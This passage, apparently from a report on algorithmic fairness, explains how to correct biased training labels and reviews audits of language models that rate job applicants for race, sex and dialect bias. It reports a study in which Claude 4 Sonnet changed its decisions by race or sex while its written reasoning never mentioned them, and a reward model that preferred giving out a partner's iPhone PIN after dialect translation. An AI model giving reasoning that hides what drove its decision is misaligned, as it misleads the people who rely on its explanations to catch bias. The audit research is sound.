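The developer finds λ by trial and error, starting with a model trained on equal weights. The developer compares the model's favourable rate for the group with the overall rate. If the group's rate is too low, the developer raises λ, which gives the group's favourable cases more weight and its unfavourable cases less. The developer then retrains the model and repeats the process until the gap closes. Reweighing made the same kind of correction in the hiring example, where it gave group B's favourable cases 8/3 times the weight of its unfavourable ones. But Jiang and Nachum keep adjusting the weights until the model's predictions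 meet the criterion, whereas reweighing stops once the training data meet it. They also prefer weights to relabelling because a court might regard changed labels as falsified data.

Jiang and Nachum tested their method on images of handwritten digits, after changing the labels of a random 20 per cent of the training images to "2". A model trained on the altered labels identified 88.2 per cent of new digits correctly. Their method raised this to 96.2 per cent, close to the 97.9 per cent achieved with the true labels. The test was favourable because they gave the method the share of digits that should be 2s. Anyone would need outside evidence to supply the equivalent figure for a firm's good employees.

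Using the wrong criterion can make a model much less accurate. On data about crime in American communities, the method cut the gap in predictions from 42 points to 1 but raised the error rate from 11.6 to 30.1 per cent. The dataset counts 30 per cent of communities as high-crime, so a model that called every community low-crime would have been just as accurate. If the recorded crime rates are mostly right, assuming equal rates made the model useless.

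### When a fairness constraint recovers the truth

*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) proves that a fairness constraint can increase accuracy if the labels are biased, although developers usually expect it to reduce accuracy. The paper studies a constraint called equal opportunity, which requires the model to accept the same share of people recorded as successes in each group.

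Take 300 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. Half of each group look suitable on paper. Of those who look suitable, 90 per cent would do the job well, compared with 10 per cent of the rest. The best rule is therefore to accept everyone who looks suitable. Managers recorded group A's performance accurately, but in group B they recorded a random 60 per cent of the successes as failures.

| | Recorded successes | Recorded failures |
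|---|---|---|
| Group A, looks suitable | 135 | 15 |
| Group A, does not | 15 | 135 |
| Group B, looks suitable | 18 | 32 |
| Group B, does not | 2 | 48 |

The best rule makes 64 mistakes when judged by these records. A model that accepts the suitable people from group A and nobody from group B makes only 50, so ordinary training would produce this model. In reality, this model makes 80 mistakes and the best rule makes 40.

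Equal opportunity rules out the model that rejects everyone in group B, because that model accepts 90 per cent of the recorded successes in group A and none in group B. The best rule satisfies the constraint because it accepts 90 per cent of the recorded successes in each group, 135 of 150 in group A and 18 of 20 in group B. It also makes the fewest recorded mistakes of all the rules that satisfy the constraint, so training under the constraint produces it without anyone having to estimate how biased the managers were.

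Blum and Stangl's theorem covers this example under these assumptions:

- The best rule accepts the same share of each group and is wrong equally often in both. The groups therefore have the same true success rate.
- Group A's records are accurate.
- In group B, successes stay in the data with probability β₁ and failures with probability β₀, and managers record a share ν of the remaining successes as failures. None of this depends on the person's covariates.

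Let r be group B's share of the population and η the error rate of the best rule. The constrained model recovers the best rule if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₁(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₀] > 0 and

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₀ − ηβ₁(1 − 2ν)] > 0.

Both conditions hold for any amount of this kind of bias if group B is at most a third of the population and the best rule is wrong less than a quarter of the time. Group A's accurate records then outweigh group B's records. If the upper expression is negative, the constrained model rejects everyone in both groups. This would happen, for example, if group B made up three-quarters of the applicants, the best rule were wrong 30 per cent of the time, and managers still mislabelled 60 per cent of group B's successes. If the lower expression is negative, the model accepts everyone.

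*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) proves that these conditions are necessary as well as sufficient in Blum and Stangl's setting. It also extends the result to error rates that vary from person to person, within a limit.

The assumption of equal success rates matters more in practice. Suppose only 30 of group B's 100 applicants look suitable. The best rule then accepts 27 of the 34 people in group B who would succeed, or 79 per cent, compared with 90 per cent in group A. This violates equal opportunity, so training the model to satisfy equal opportunity pushes it towards a worse rule.

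Similar corrections can fail where equal opportunity works:

- **Equalized odds** also requires equal acceptance rates among recorded failures. In the example, the best rule accepts 10 per cent of these in group A and 40 per cent in group B, because 30 of group B's 80 recorded failures were really successes. The constraint therefore rules out the best rule.
- **Equal selection rates** fail if successful members of group B are missing from the data. If half of group A looks suitable but only a third of the remaining records from group B do, the model has to accept unsuitable people from B or reject suitable ones from A.
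- **Reweighing** works if group B's successes are missing or mislabelled, but can fail when mislabelling combines with missing failures. Suppose group B has 20 successes and 60 failures, two-thirds of the failures are missing, and managers record half the successes as failures. The data then show 10 successes in 40 records. If group A's success rate is also 25 per cent, every weight is 1 and the correction does nothing.

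### How equal error rates can preserve bias

The managers in Blum and Stangl's example mislabelled people at random, so no model could learn whom they would mark down. Real prejudice often follows a pattern. Suppose each group has 100 workers, and half of them do the job well. Managers record everyone correctly except 30 good workers in group B, whom they record as failures. These 30 all live in a district where only group B lives.

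A model whose inputs include where people live can learn to reject everyone from that district. If it also predicts everyone else's label correctly, it accepts 50 people from group A and 20 from group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded successes rejected | 0% | 0% |
| Recorded failures accepted | 0% | 0% |
| Good workers rejected | 0% | 60% |

The model satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds perfectly, so adding either constraint changes nothing. It would also pass an audit of error rates. The developer has to get new ratings for at least some of the workers from people the managers didn't influence.

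### Changing the training or the output

Developers have several ways to impose a criterion once they have chosen one.

**Constrained optimisation** adds a penalty for unfairness to the quantity that training tries to reduce:

total loss = prediction error + λ × gap between groups.

A larger λ makes the model give up more accuracy to close the gap. Jiang and Nachum found this kind of training unstable. In some of their tests, it produced models with larger errors and gaps than the alternatives did.

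In **adversarial training**, as *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) describes it, a second model learns to predict each person's group from the first model's predictions. The first model learns to predict the label while making the group harder to predict. If the second model does no better than chance, the first model's predictions carry no usable information about the group. The method treats the whole difference between the groups' predictions as illegitimate, unless the developer also gives the second model the true label.

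**Group-specific thresholds** give each group its own cut-off and leave the model unchanged. In 2016, Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed equal opportunity and equalized odds, along with adjustments of this kind to achieve them. When the scores are accurate, lowering one group's cut-off can lead to many more defaults, as the invented bank from the outcome tests shows. With a single cut-off at 50 per cent, it lent to 91 per cent of the people in group A who would repay and 76 per cent of those in group B. To raise group B's figure to 91 per cent, the bank would have to lend to about 25 of the 40 applicants in B with a 30 per cent chance of repaying, and about 17 of those 25 would default. If the scores instead understate group B's chances, many of those loans would be repaid.

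**Training for counterfactual fairness** means predicting only from background factors that group membership doesn't affect. The developer still has to know what caused the gap, as the example of docked ratings and worse training showed.

### A corrected bail score

*Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2025) presents a corrected risk score built with data from the New York court system, where the same three economists had earlier measured the racial gap in bail decisions. The score corrects both for inputs that differ by race among people with the same outcome and for outcomes that are missing because defendants were detained.

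They began with a conventional score, a linear regression that predicts misconduct from 12 facts about each defendant, such as age, past convictions and the current charge. It doesn't use race, and it learns only from released defendants. Let Y* be 1 if a defendant would commit misconduct on release, and G be 1 for Black defendants. For each input Xₖ, Arnold and colleagues estimate

Xₖ = μₖ + ΓₖG + ψₖY* + error.

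Γₖ is the average difference in that input between Black and white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. If the score gives the input a weight of βₖ, the racial gap in scores among such defendants is

Δ = Σₖ Γₖβₖ.

For example, suppose Black defendants are 8 percentage points more likely than white defendants with the same Y* to have a felony conviction, perhaps because police and prosecutors treated them more harshly. If a felony conviction adds 10 points to the score, this input alone adds 0.8 points to the gap.

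The correction subtracts the difference from each input:

X̃ₖ = Xₖ − ΓₖG.

A felony conviction would then count as 0.92 for a Black defendant and 1 for a white defendant, and no conviction would count as −0.08 for a Black defendant and 0 for a white defendant. Any linear score built from the adjusted inputs has the same average for Black and white defendants with the same Y*. Subtracting the entire racial difference in each input would not generally achieve this, because some of that difference may reflect a real difference in misconduct.

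Nobody knows Y* for detained defendants, but the regressions need only a few averages, such as the overall misconduct rate and how often misconduct and a felony conviction occur together. Arnold and colleagues estimate these by extrapolating from lenient judges, as in their earlier study. Their data cover 567,687 cases and 265 judges.

| Score | Racial gap at equal misconduct potential | Squared error |
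|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.5 points | – |
| Corrected for missing outcomes only | 2.7 points | about 12.5% lower |
| Corrected for missing outcomes and inputs | 0 | 12.1% lower |

The conventional score was 2.5 points, or 8 per cent, higher for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Arnold and colleagues call the combined result "a rare 'free lunch'" because it improves both fairness and accuracy. All of the gain in accuracy comes from correcting for the missing outcomes, since removing the racial gap slightly reduces accuracy, as it usually does.

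They also tried constraining the regression so that Δ is zero, and subtracting Δ from Black defendants' scores. All three versions were about equally accurate. Subtracting Δ is the most flexible because it also works for nonlinear scores.

Where judges are not randomly assigned, a developer could estimate the adjustments from released defendants alone. In New York this left a gap of only 0.2 to 0.4 points, though the gap might be larger where decision-makers rely more on information missing from the file.

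The correction relies on recorded misconduct being accurate, so any police bias in the arrest records stays in the corrected score. Arnold and colleagues found a gap of 2.4 points in the conventional score when they predicted rearrest alone, compared with 1.1 points when they predicted missed court dates.

The corrected score also carries a legal risk, because it uses each defendant's race to adjust the inputs. Arnold and colleagues explain that a conventional score may create liability for disparate impact, while a corrected one may create liability for disparate treatment. They consider the corrected score's legal standing unclear. Now that American federal agencies have stopped enforcing disparate impact, a disparate-treatment claim is the greater risk for an agency that adopts a corrected score.

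### Whether equity belongs in the prediction

Some economists, including Rambachan and colleagues, argue that a designer shouldn't alter the prediction for the sake of equity. A predictor, in their view, only summarises what the data show about the outcome, and removing inputs or adding a fairness constraint can throw away useful information. They say a designer who cares about equity should predict as accurately as possible, using the protected characteristic if it helps, and then choose a fairer rule for acting on the predictions. For instance, a college could set a separate cut-off for each group and still admit the strongest applicants from each.

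*An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, by Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, extends the argument to private firms, some of which may want to discriminate. In their model, the best regulation requires firms to disclose their algorithms but does not restrict how they train them. With disclosure, using algorithms leads to less discrimination than leaving every decision to people.

The argument is strong when the label is accurate and one organisation controls both the prediction and the decision. It is harder to follow in other cases:

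- The label may be wrong. Rambachan and colleagues acknowledge that many decisions have no precise outcome to predict, and that the choice of label can have large effects. A lower cut-off is a poor substitute for a better label, because it can't move the people whom the model ranked wrongly within their own group.
- The supplier of a score may not control how customers use it. A court that buys a risk score may apply a single cut-off whatever the supplier recommends.
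- The law may forbid separate cut-offs. A designer who can't act on equity openly at the decision stage has a reason to do it earlier, though a correction that uses race may run into the same law.

In the bail example, the two positions differ less than they seem to. Correcting for missing outcomes makes the predictions more accurate, so it fits Rambachan and colleagues' advice. They would object only to adjusting the inputs by race, which reduced accuracy slightly.

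### Comparing the methods

Most comparisons train and test models on the same biased labels, so methods that reproduce the bias score well. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) avoided this in *ABCFair* by training models on people's guesses about how 856 school pupils would do, and testing them against both the guesses and the pupils' actual results.

Fairer models were less accurate when measured against the guesses but more accurate when measured against the actual results. The methods with the best trade-off on the guesses did worse than the others on the actual results. The dataset is small and the actual results may also contain some bias, but the findings support Blum and Stangl's point with real people's judgements.

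Defrance and colleagues also compared ten methods on large American census datasets. When they predicted who had public health insurance, the results depended heavily on whether the model produced a yes-or-no decision or a score:

- For decisions, they limited the gap for each of several protected characteristics. Only two methods could meet the strictest limit. Group-specific thresholds kept accuracy at 77.5 per cent, against 78.8 per cent with no correction, while a form of constrained optimisation fell to 49.6 per cent.
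- For scores, the same threshold method did badly. Its chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one fell from 81 per cent to about 69 per cent. One of the penalty methods lost nothing.

Very small gaps between groups were hard to reach with methods that change the data. Defrance and colleagues found larger gaps with every method when they compared combined groups, such as women of a particular race, than when they looked at one characteristic at a time.

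Reviewers disagree about which stage is best. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) says that methods applied during training typically give the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness. But Defrance and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Cruz and Hardt in which no method applied to the data or the training beat group-specific thresholds on a good unconstrained model. The Cruz and Hardt study is better evidence if the organisation needs decisions rather than scores and may lawfully use the protected characteristic in each decision.

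Developers who can't do that may have to change the data. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) tested corrections on synthetic records that protect people's privacy, and found that reweighing reduced accuracy less than the other methods that alter the data. Developers use thresholds and other output corrections least. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) found them in 17 per cent of the GitHub projects it examined, compared with 38 per cent for changes to the data and 45 per cent for changes to training.

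A correction can narrow the gap between groups without making anyone better off. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) cites research on image recognition in which corrections narrowed the gap by making the model worse for every group. Developers should therefore report each group's results before and after a correction, as well as the gap between groups.

### From diagnosis to method

The right correction depends on what is wrong with the records:

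| Diagnosis | Correction to try | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The label measures the wrong thing, and a better measure exists | Train on the better measure | Its accuracy in each group |
| The label is a past decision, and outcomes exist for some people | Train on outcomes, with a correction for the missing ones | Whether cases reached decision-makers at random |
| Raters marked down one group at random, and true success rates are equal | Equal-opportunity constraint or reweighing | Outside evidence of equal rates, and whether people are missing from the data |
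| Raters marked down an identifiable part of a group | New ratings from independent people | Whether the model can predict which labels are wrong |
| Inputs differ by group among people with the same outcome | Subtract that difference from each input | The outcome's accuracy, and whether the law allows it |
| The label and inputs are accurate, and outcomes really differ | Keep the accurate predictor and change the decision rule | The law on group-specific cut-offs |

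If the developer can't tell which row applies, the best use of money is probably to collect a small sample with better labels. A firm could have independent assessors re-rate a few hundred employees, then test every candidate correction against those ratings. The sample may be too small to train a model on, but it can show whether a correction makes the predictions more accurate.

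## Language models that judge people

The corrections described so far start from a table of past decisions that a developer can inspect. An employer has no such table when it asks a large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, to rate job applicants. The employer gives the model a CV and instructions in plain English, and gets a rating back without training anything.

### No single label to correct

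Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. In post-training, developers adjust the model to give answers that people find helpful and harmless, often by having raters compare pairs of answers.

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) contrasts language models with ordinary supervised models, which learn from applications that people have already rated. A language model's assessment of an applicant may reflect stereotypes on web pages, the preferences of people who rated the model's answers during training, or the developer's attempts to remove bias. None of these is a column in the training data that someone could replace, as Obermeyer and colleagues replaced medical costs with a measure of illness. Investigators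 therefore mostly study how the model's answers change when they change its input.

### The paired-input audit

The usual test is the one Joe Collier ran at St George's, repeated thousands of times:

1. Take an application and make copies that differ only in a sign of the person's group, such as a name, a pronoun or a dialect.
2. Submit each copy separately with the same instructions.
3. Compare the answers within each pair.

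Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of invented profiles for about 6,000 real American job adverts. The profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a typically white name and the other a typically Black name. The model answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. If b is the number of pairs in which only the white-named applicant got a yes, c the number in which only the Black-named applicant did, and N the number of pairs, then

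gap = (b − c) / N.

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, b was 953 and c was 443, so the gap was 510 / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points in favour of white names. To check whether chance could explain this, Gao and colleagues calculated

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c),

which comes to about 186. Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5 per cent level.

The gap can be small even when many decisions change. For GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026, the gap was only 0.1 points, but the two answers differed in 7 per cent of pairs, about equally often in each direction. Some of these changes may be random. In early tests by Gaebler and colleagues, which used the models' default settings, the same application's rating varied by around half a point on a five-point scale between runs. An auditor should therefore also submit exact duplicates to measure how often answers change at random.

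### Earlier models: teachers and dialect

Gaebler and colleagues took 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district and made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four races and two sexes. They changed names, titles and pronouns, and gave every applicant a college from the same short list. The models read each applicant's résumé and interview transcript, wrote a summary, and rated the applicant from 1 to 5.

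The models generally rated women slightly higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants slightly higher than white ones. The published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025), reports the same pattern. It covers 11 models, none newer than July 2024. According to its supplemental material, the gaps amounted to a few percentage points in hiring rates and were largest when only top-rated applicants got the job. The pattern persisted in GPT-3.5 with reworded instructions, without the interviews, and with the job moved to a mostly white district in West Virginia.

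Tests of dialect gave the opposite result. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a translation into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and its translation begins "I am so happy". The researchers asked language models what a person who says each version tends to be like, and compared the probabilities the models gave to words such as "lazy" and "intelligent". They also compared tweets in the two dialects that didn't match in meaning, since people who speak differently often write about different things.

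The 12 models, of which GPT-4 was the newest, matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In invented trials where a tweet by the defendant was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7 per cent of defendants who used African American English and 62.1 per cent of those who used standard English. When told that the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7 per cent of cases for African American English and 22.8 per cent for standard English. These trials show that dialect can affect a model's judgement, but because courts don't decide cases this way, they don't measure how much dialect would matter alongside real evidence. Tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text suggested that a general bias against non-standard writing did not adequately explain the results.

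When Hofmann and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly about African Americans, the models' strongest associations were all positive. An auditor who only asked about race directly would have missed the prejudice they showed in response to dialect.

### Models released in 2026

Gao and colleagues' panel includes four models from 2026, which the table lists below three older ones. A positive figure means that the model favours white or male names, and "n.s." means that the gap could easily be zero.

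| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | +2.12 points | +1.92 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | −0.35 (n.s.) | −5.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Qwen3.5 397B (2026) | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4 mini (2026) | −0.14 (n.s.) | +0.11 (n.s.) |
| Gemma 4 31B (2026) | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 (2026) | −1.60 | −0.67 |

For comparison, a field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters at 108 large American companies found a gap of 1.6 points in favour of white names. The newer models' gaps are about the same size or smaller, and mostly in the other direction. Gao and colleagues consider a gap in either direction unfair, because it means a name affects who gets an interview.

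Gao and colleagues conclude that the bias reversed between 2023 and 2024 models. The evidence for this is thin, because GPT-3.5 Turbo is the only 2023 model they tested. Gaebler and colleagues tested others from that year, including Claude 2, as well as a later version of GPT-3.5, and found that models generally favoured women and minority applicants. The task may matter as much as the year. Gao and colleagues asked for a one-word answer about a short profile, and GPT-3.5 Turbo answered yes for 91 per cent of applicants, while Gaebler and colleagues asked for a graded assessment of a full application for a teaching job.

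Gao and colleagues also turned off step-by-step reasoning in the models that can do it before answering, and the newest model they tested dates from April 2026. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the most capable models of late 2026 behave when they reason at length.

### Why studies disagree about who benefits

*Who Gets the Callback?* (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, 2025) asked several mid-sized open models to choose between an equally qualified man and woman for an interview, for each of 332,044 job adverts. Most models favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs. The models were given only the advert and the candidates' sexes, with no CV, which leaves more room for stereotypes about occupations. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) tested six open models on recruitment tasks, varying the wording of adverts, and found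 that an explicit demographic label was the main cause of bias.

In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, Rozado (2025) had 22 models choose between two CVs, one with a man's first name and one with a woman's, and then choose again with the names swapped. The models chose the woman more often. In follow-up work, the Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* reports no apparent difference when models rated the same kind of CVs one at a time. A forced choice can magnify a slight preference. If a model always rates one of two equal candidates 4.0 and the other 4.1, their average ratings are almost the same, but the model will choose the second candidate every time.

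Language models also show more dialect bias when they compare texts directly. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models from 2024 rate Hofmann and colleagues' paired tweets on 12 traits. The models rated African American English as less intelligent and more aggressive, and the differences were larger when they saw both versions of a tweet together. This increase was less consistent across other versions of Llama. An employer that uses a model to rank applicants against each other should therefore audit the ranking, because separate ratings may look fair even if the ranking is biased.

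Naming the dialect increased the bias further, whereas Hofmann and colleagues found that models speak well of African Americans when asked directly. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because Hofmann and colleagues asked about a group of people, while Kondapally and colleagues asked the model to rate a piece of writing labeled with its dialect.

VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) describes a study in which five leading models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men compared with equally qualified candidates. Averaging over both sexes can hide the bias against Black men. If Black women gain 1.5 points and Black men lose 1.5, the average racial gap is zero.

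### What changing a name cannot reveal

Suppose a model gives lower ratings to anyone with a two-year gap in employment, even though such gaps do not predict poor work. More women than men have these gaps. A paired audit that changes only the name on a CV would miss the problem because the rating would stay the same. Similarly, changing an applicant's race did not reveal the problem with the lender that decided by district.

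A paired audit holds fixed the other ways in which real groups of applicants differ, so it tests for something close to disparate treatment. Dialect audits go a little further because they vary a feature of how people write. Jung and colleagues warn that generative models may reward vague ideas of "leadership" or "fit" in ways that disadvantage some groups without using race or sex. To detect this, an employer needs data on real applicants and on how well people later did the job, so that it can run a risk-adjusted regression of the model's recommendations.

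Comparing selection rates among real applicants is a useful first step, but the result can depend on the cut-off. In the Texas data, GPT-3.5 gave its top rating to Black and Hispanic applicants more often than to white applicants. When Gaebler and colleagues instead counted everyone rated 4 or above, white applicants had the higher selection rate. Both estimates were imprecise, and the groups may have differed in their qualifications.

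### A hiring tool that passed overall

Selection rates can also mislead when an auditor pools many jobs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study, examined about 4.2 million applications that the company pymetrics had screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks, and a separate model for each role compared their play with that of at least 50 current employees. These models were not language models and were not given applicants' names, and pymetrics tried to remove group differences during training.

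Across all jobs, the software recommended 58.3 per cent of white applicants, 53.3 per cent of Asian applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants. The lowest rate is 90 per cent of the highest, which is above the four-fifths threshold. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each job separately. They counted a job only if the ratio was below 80 per cent and the difference was statistically significant after adjusting for the number of tests.

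| Type of job | Positions with adverse impact on Black applicants | On Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| Office and administrative support | 7.3% | 4.7% |
| Business and finance | 13.9% | 7.1% |
| Management | 14.7% | 0% |
| Computing and mathematics | 16.7% | 11.5% |
| All positions with enough data | 10.6% | 5.3% |

The affected positions received 26 per cent of all applications from Black people and 15 per cent of those from Asian people. If the software had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most successful group for each of these jobs, about 40,800 more applications would have gone forward.

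An invented example shows how the total hides this. A vendor screens for ten jobs, each with 100 Black and 100 white applicants. For nine jobs it recommends 60 applicants from each group, but for the tenth it recommends 60 white applicants and 30 Black applicants. The overall rates are 60 per cent for white applicants and 57 per cent for Black applicants, a ratio of 0.95, while the ratio for the tenth job is 0.5. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Bana describes a model that over-selects a group for warehouse jobs and under-selects it for finance jobs. Such opposite gaps could cancel out in the total, but the published figures are more one-sided, since only 0.5 per cent of positions had an adverse impact on white applicants.

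These are raw rates, so they do not show that the software was wrong about who would do well. They would support the first element of a disparate-impact claim, and the employer would then have to justify using the games. The counts are probably too low, because only about 40 per cent of applicants stated their race and the researchers left out jobs with fewer than 30 who did. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, but the tool would pass because the city's guidance lets a vendor pool data from many employers.

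Applicants can also be assessed by the same vendor repeatedly. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4 per cent were recommended for none, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. In the field experiment by Kline and colleagues, where employers used their own methods, rejections looked independent. If many employers come to rely on one language model, its errors could affect the same applicants each time they apply for a job.

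### Instructions and removing names

The easiest correction is to tell the model not to discriminate. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reports that this worked in simple tests, where four open models had racial gaps below 2 percentage points. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With the same instructions against bias, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. All these gaps favoured Black candidates. There were also smaller gaps in favour of women.

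Karvonen and Marks suspected that the text about diversity on Meta's careers page caused the gaps, but the gaps remained after they removed it. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering eliminated the racial gap, but the gap returned when the instructions also said to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. So although GPT-5.4 mini was neutral with Gao and colleagues' short prompt, it may not be in a company's own system.

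An employer that relies on a model's explanations to catch bias can miss it. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the researchers changed the candidate's apparent race or sex, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

Prompts have also had mixed success in reducing dialect bias. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) used a language model to score answers for bias from 1 to 10. Giving Claude Haiku a role cut the difference in scores between dialects from 2.03 to 0.67 points, but this failed with Llama 3.2. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased Llama's bias. The scores varied widely between answers, so even the improvement for Claude is uncertain.

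Another option is to delete names before the model reads the file. The model is then certain to pass an audit that changes only names, but the deletion may not change who gets hired. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and sex, the ratios between groups' selection rates barely changed. A simple statistical model could still predict both traits accurately from the remaining text.

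Karvonen and Marks found a similar leak when they removed names from résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. Models favoured candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. An employer could also delete colleges from résumés, but a candidate's college is often relevant to the job.

### Further training on matched pairs

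Kondapally and colleagues tried retraining Llama 3.1 8B to treat dialects alike. For each tweet written in both standard English and African American English, they used the model's rating of the standard version as the right answer for both. If the model gave the standard version a 4 for intelligence and the other a 3, they trained it to give both a 4.

The retraining reduced the average difference for some traits when the model rated tweets separately. The improvement was not consistent across traits when the model saw the two versions side by side, which is closer to how an employer would rank candidates. The method also assumes the rating of the standard version was right. That is reasonable for two tweets with the same meaning, but real applications rarely come in such pairs.

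### Removing the internal representation of race or sex

Karvonen and Marks's method changes the model's internal calculations. As a model processes text, each layer produces lists of numbers called activations. A concept such as sex often corresponds to a direction in these numbers, and moving the activations along that direction makes the rest of the model process the text as more male or more female.

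To find the direction for race at one layer, the researchers averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for otherwise similar texts about white people. They took the difference between the averages, divided each number in it by its usual spread, and scaled the result to length 1. Call this direction u, and let b be the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along it. For any activation v, the correction is

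v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u,

where ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along u. Suppose the two groups' averages are at 2 and 6, so the midpoint is 4. A résumé at 5.5 moves down to 4, and one at 2.5 moves up to 4. The model can no longer tell them apart in this direction, and everything at right angles to it stays the same. The researchers did this for race and sex at every layer and every word.

The researchers found the directions using short invented scenarios and tested them on real résumés. In the realistic settings, where gaps had reached 10 points or more, the correction reduced them to below 2.5 points in every case and usually below 1. It also worked when the candidate's college was the only clue to their race, which suggests that the direction for race captures more than names.

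The intervention lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. In settings that had shown no bias, it changed average acceptance rates by at most 1.8 points.

This correction had the strongest result of the four, but an employer can apply it only to a model whose internals it can change. Most customers of commercial models would need the supplier to apply it. Karvonen and Marks compared only Black candidates with white candidates and men with women, and they left out detailed job descriptions. They cite a 2025 study by Nguyen and Tan in which a related method removed only about half the bias and worked poorly when the prompt changed. None of these methods would stop a model from penalising gaps in employment, because that penalty doesn't depend on recognising that the applicant is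 a woman.

### Bias from human raters

In a common form of post-training, raters see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers use the choices to train a reward model, which gives every answer a score r. The usual formula is

Pr(rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

The developers then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores higher. If raters choose the standard English version of two otherwise equal answers 60 per cent of the time, the reward model learns to add ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.4, to the score for standard English. A mild preference among a few hundred raters therefore pushes the language model towards standard English in every answer it learns to give.

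Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models for such preferences. They used software to translate questions and answers into African American Language, their term for the dialect. After translation, all 17 models agreed less often with the recorded choice of better answer. The drop averaged 4 percentage points and was statistically significant for 12 models. In one example, where the question asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, a reward model correctly preferred a refusal in standard English but preferred the answer that gave the PIN after translation.

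All 17 reward models also gave lower scores to answers translated into African American Language. But speakers of the dialect had rated translations made by the same method as only moderately natural, about 3 out of 5, so the models may have penalised awkward writing. On 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, six models tended to score the standard English version higher, nine tended to score the African American Language version higher, and two showed no clear difference. This comparison is also imperfect, because the texts were not answers to any question. The study gives good evidence that reward models work less well in the dialect, but weaker evidence that they mark text down for being in it.

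It also does not trace any preference to particular raters, because developers publish little about who they are. The closest evidence about raters comes from work on offensive language. Mire and colleagues note that in this work, tweets in the dialect are often labeled offensive more readily than other tweets.

Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which was not trained on human feedback, with its successor GPT-3.5, which was. On a favourability scale from −2 to 2, the models' overt associations with African Americans rose from 0.2 to 1.0, while their associations with African American English hardly changed, from −1.1 to −1.0. This suggests that the prejudice against the dialect came from the pretraining text, and that feedback neither caused nor removed it. The researchers point out that common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat African American English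 and Standard American English equally.

Post-training may also explain why many models now favour women and minority candidates. Gaebler and colleagues suspect that developers overcorrected for bias, but they did not test this. Their explanation would fit the contrast between names and dialect. Researchers could test it directly by giving the same applications to one model before and after post-training, and to versions of it trained on the choices of different groups of raters.
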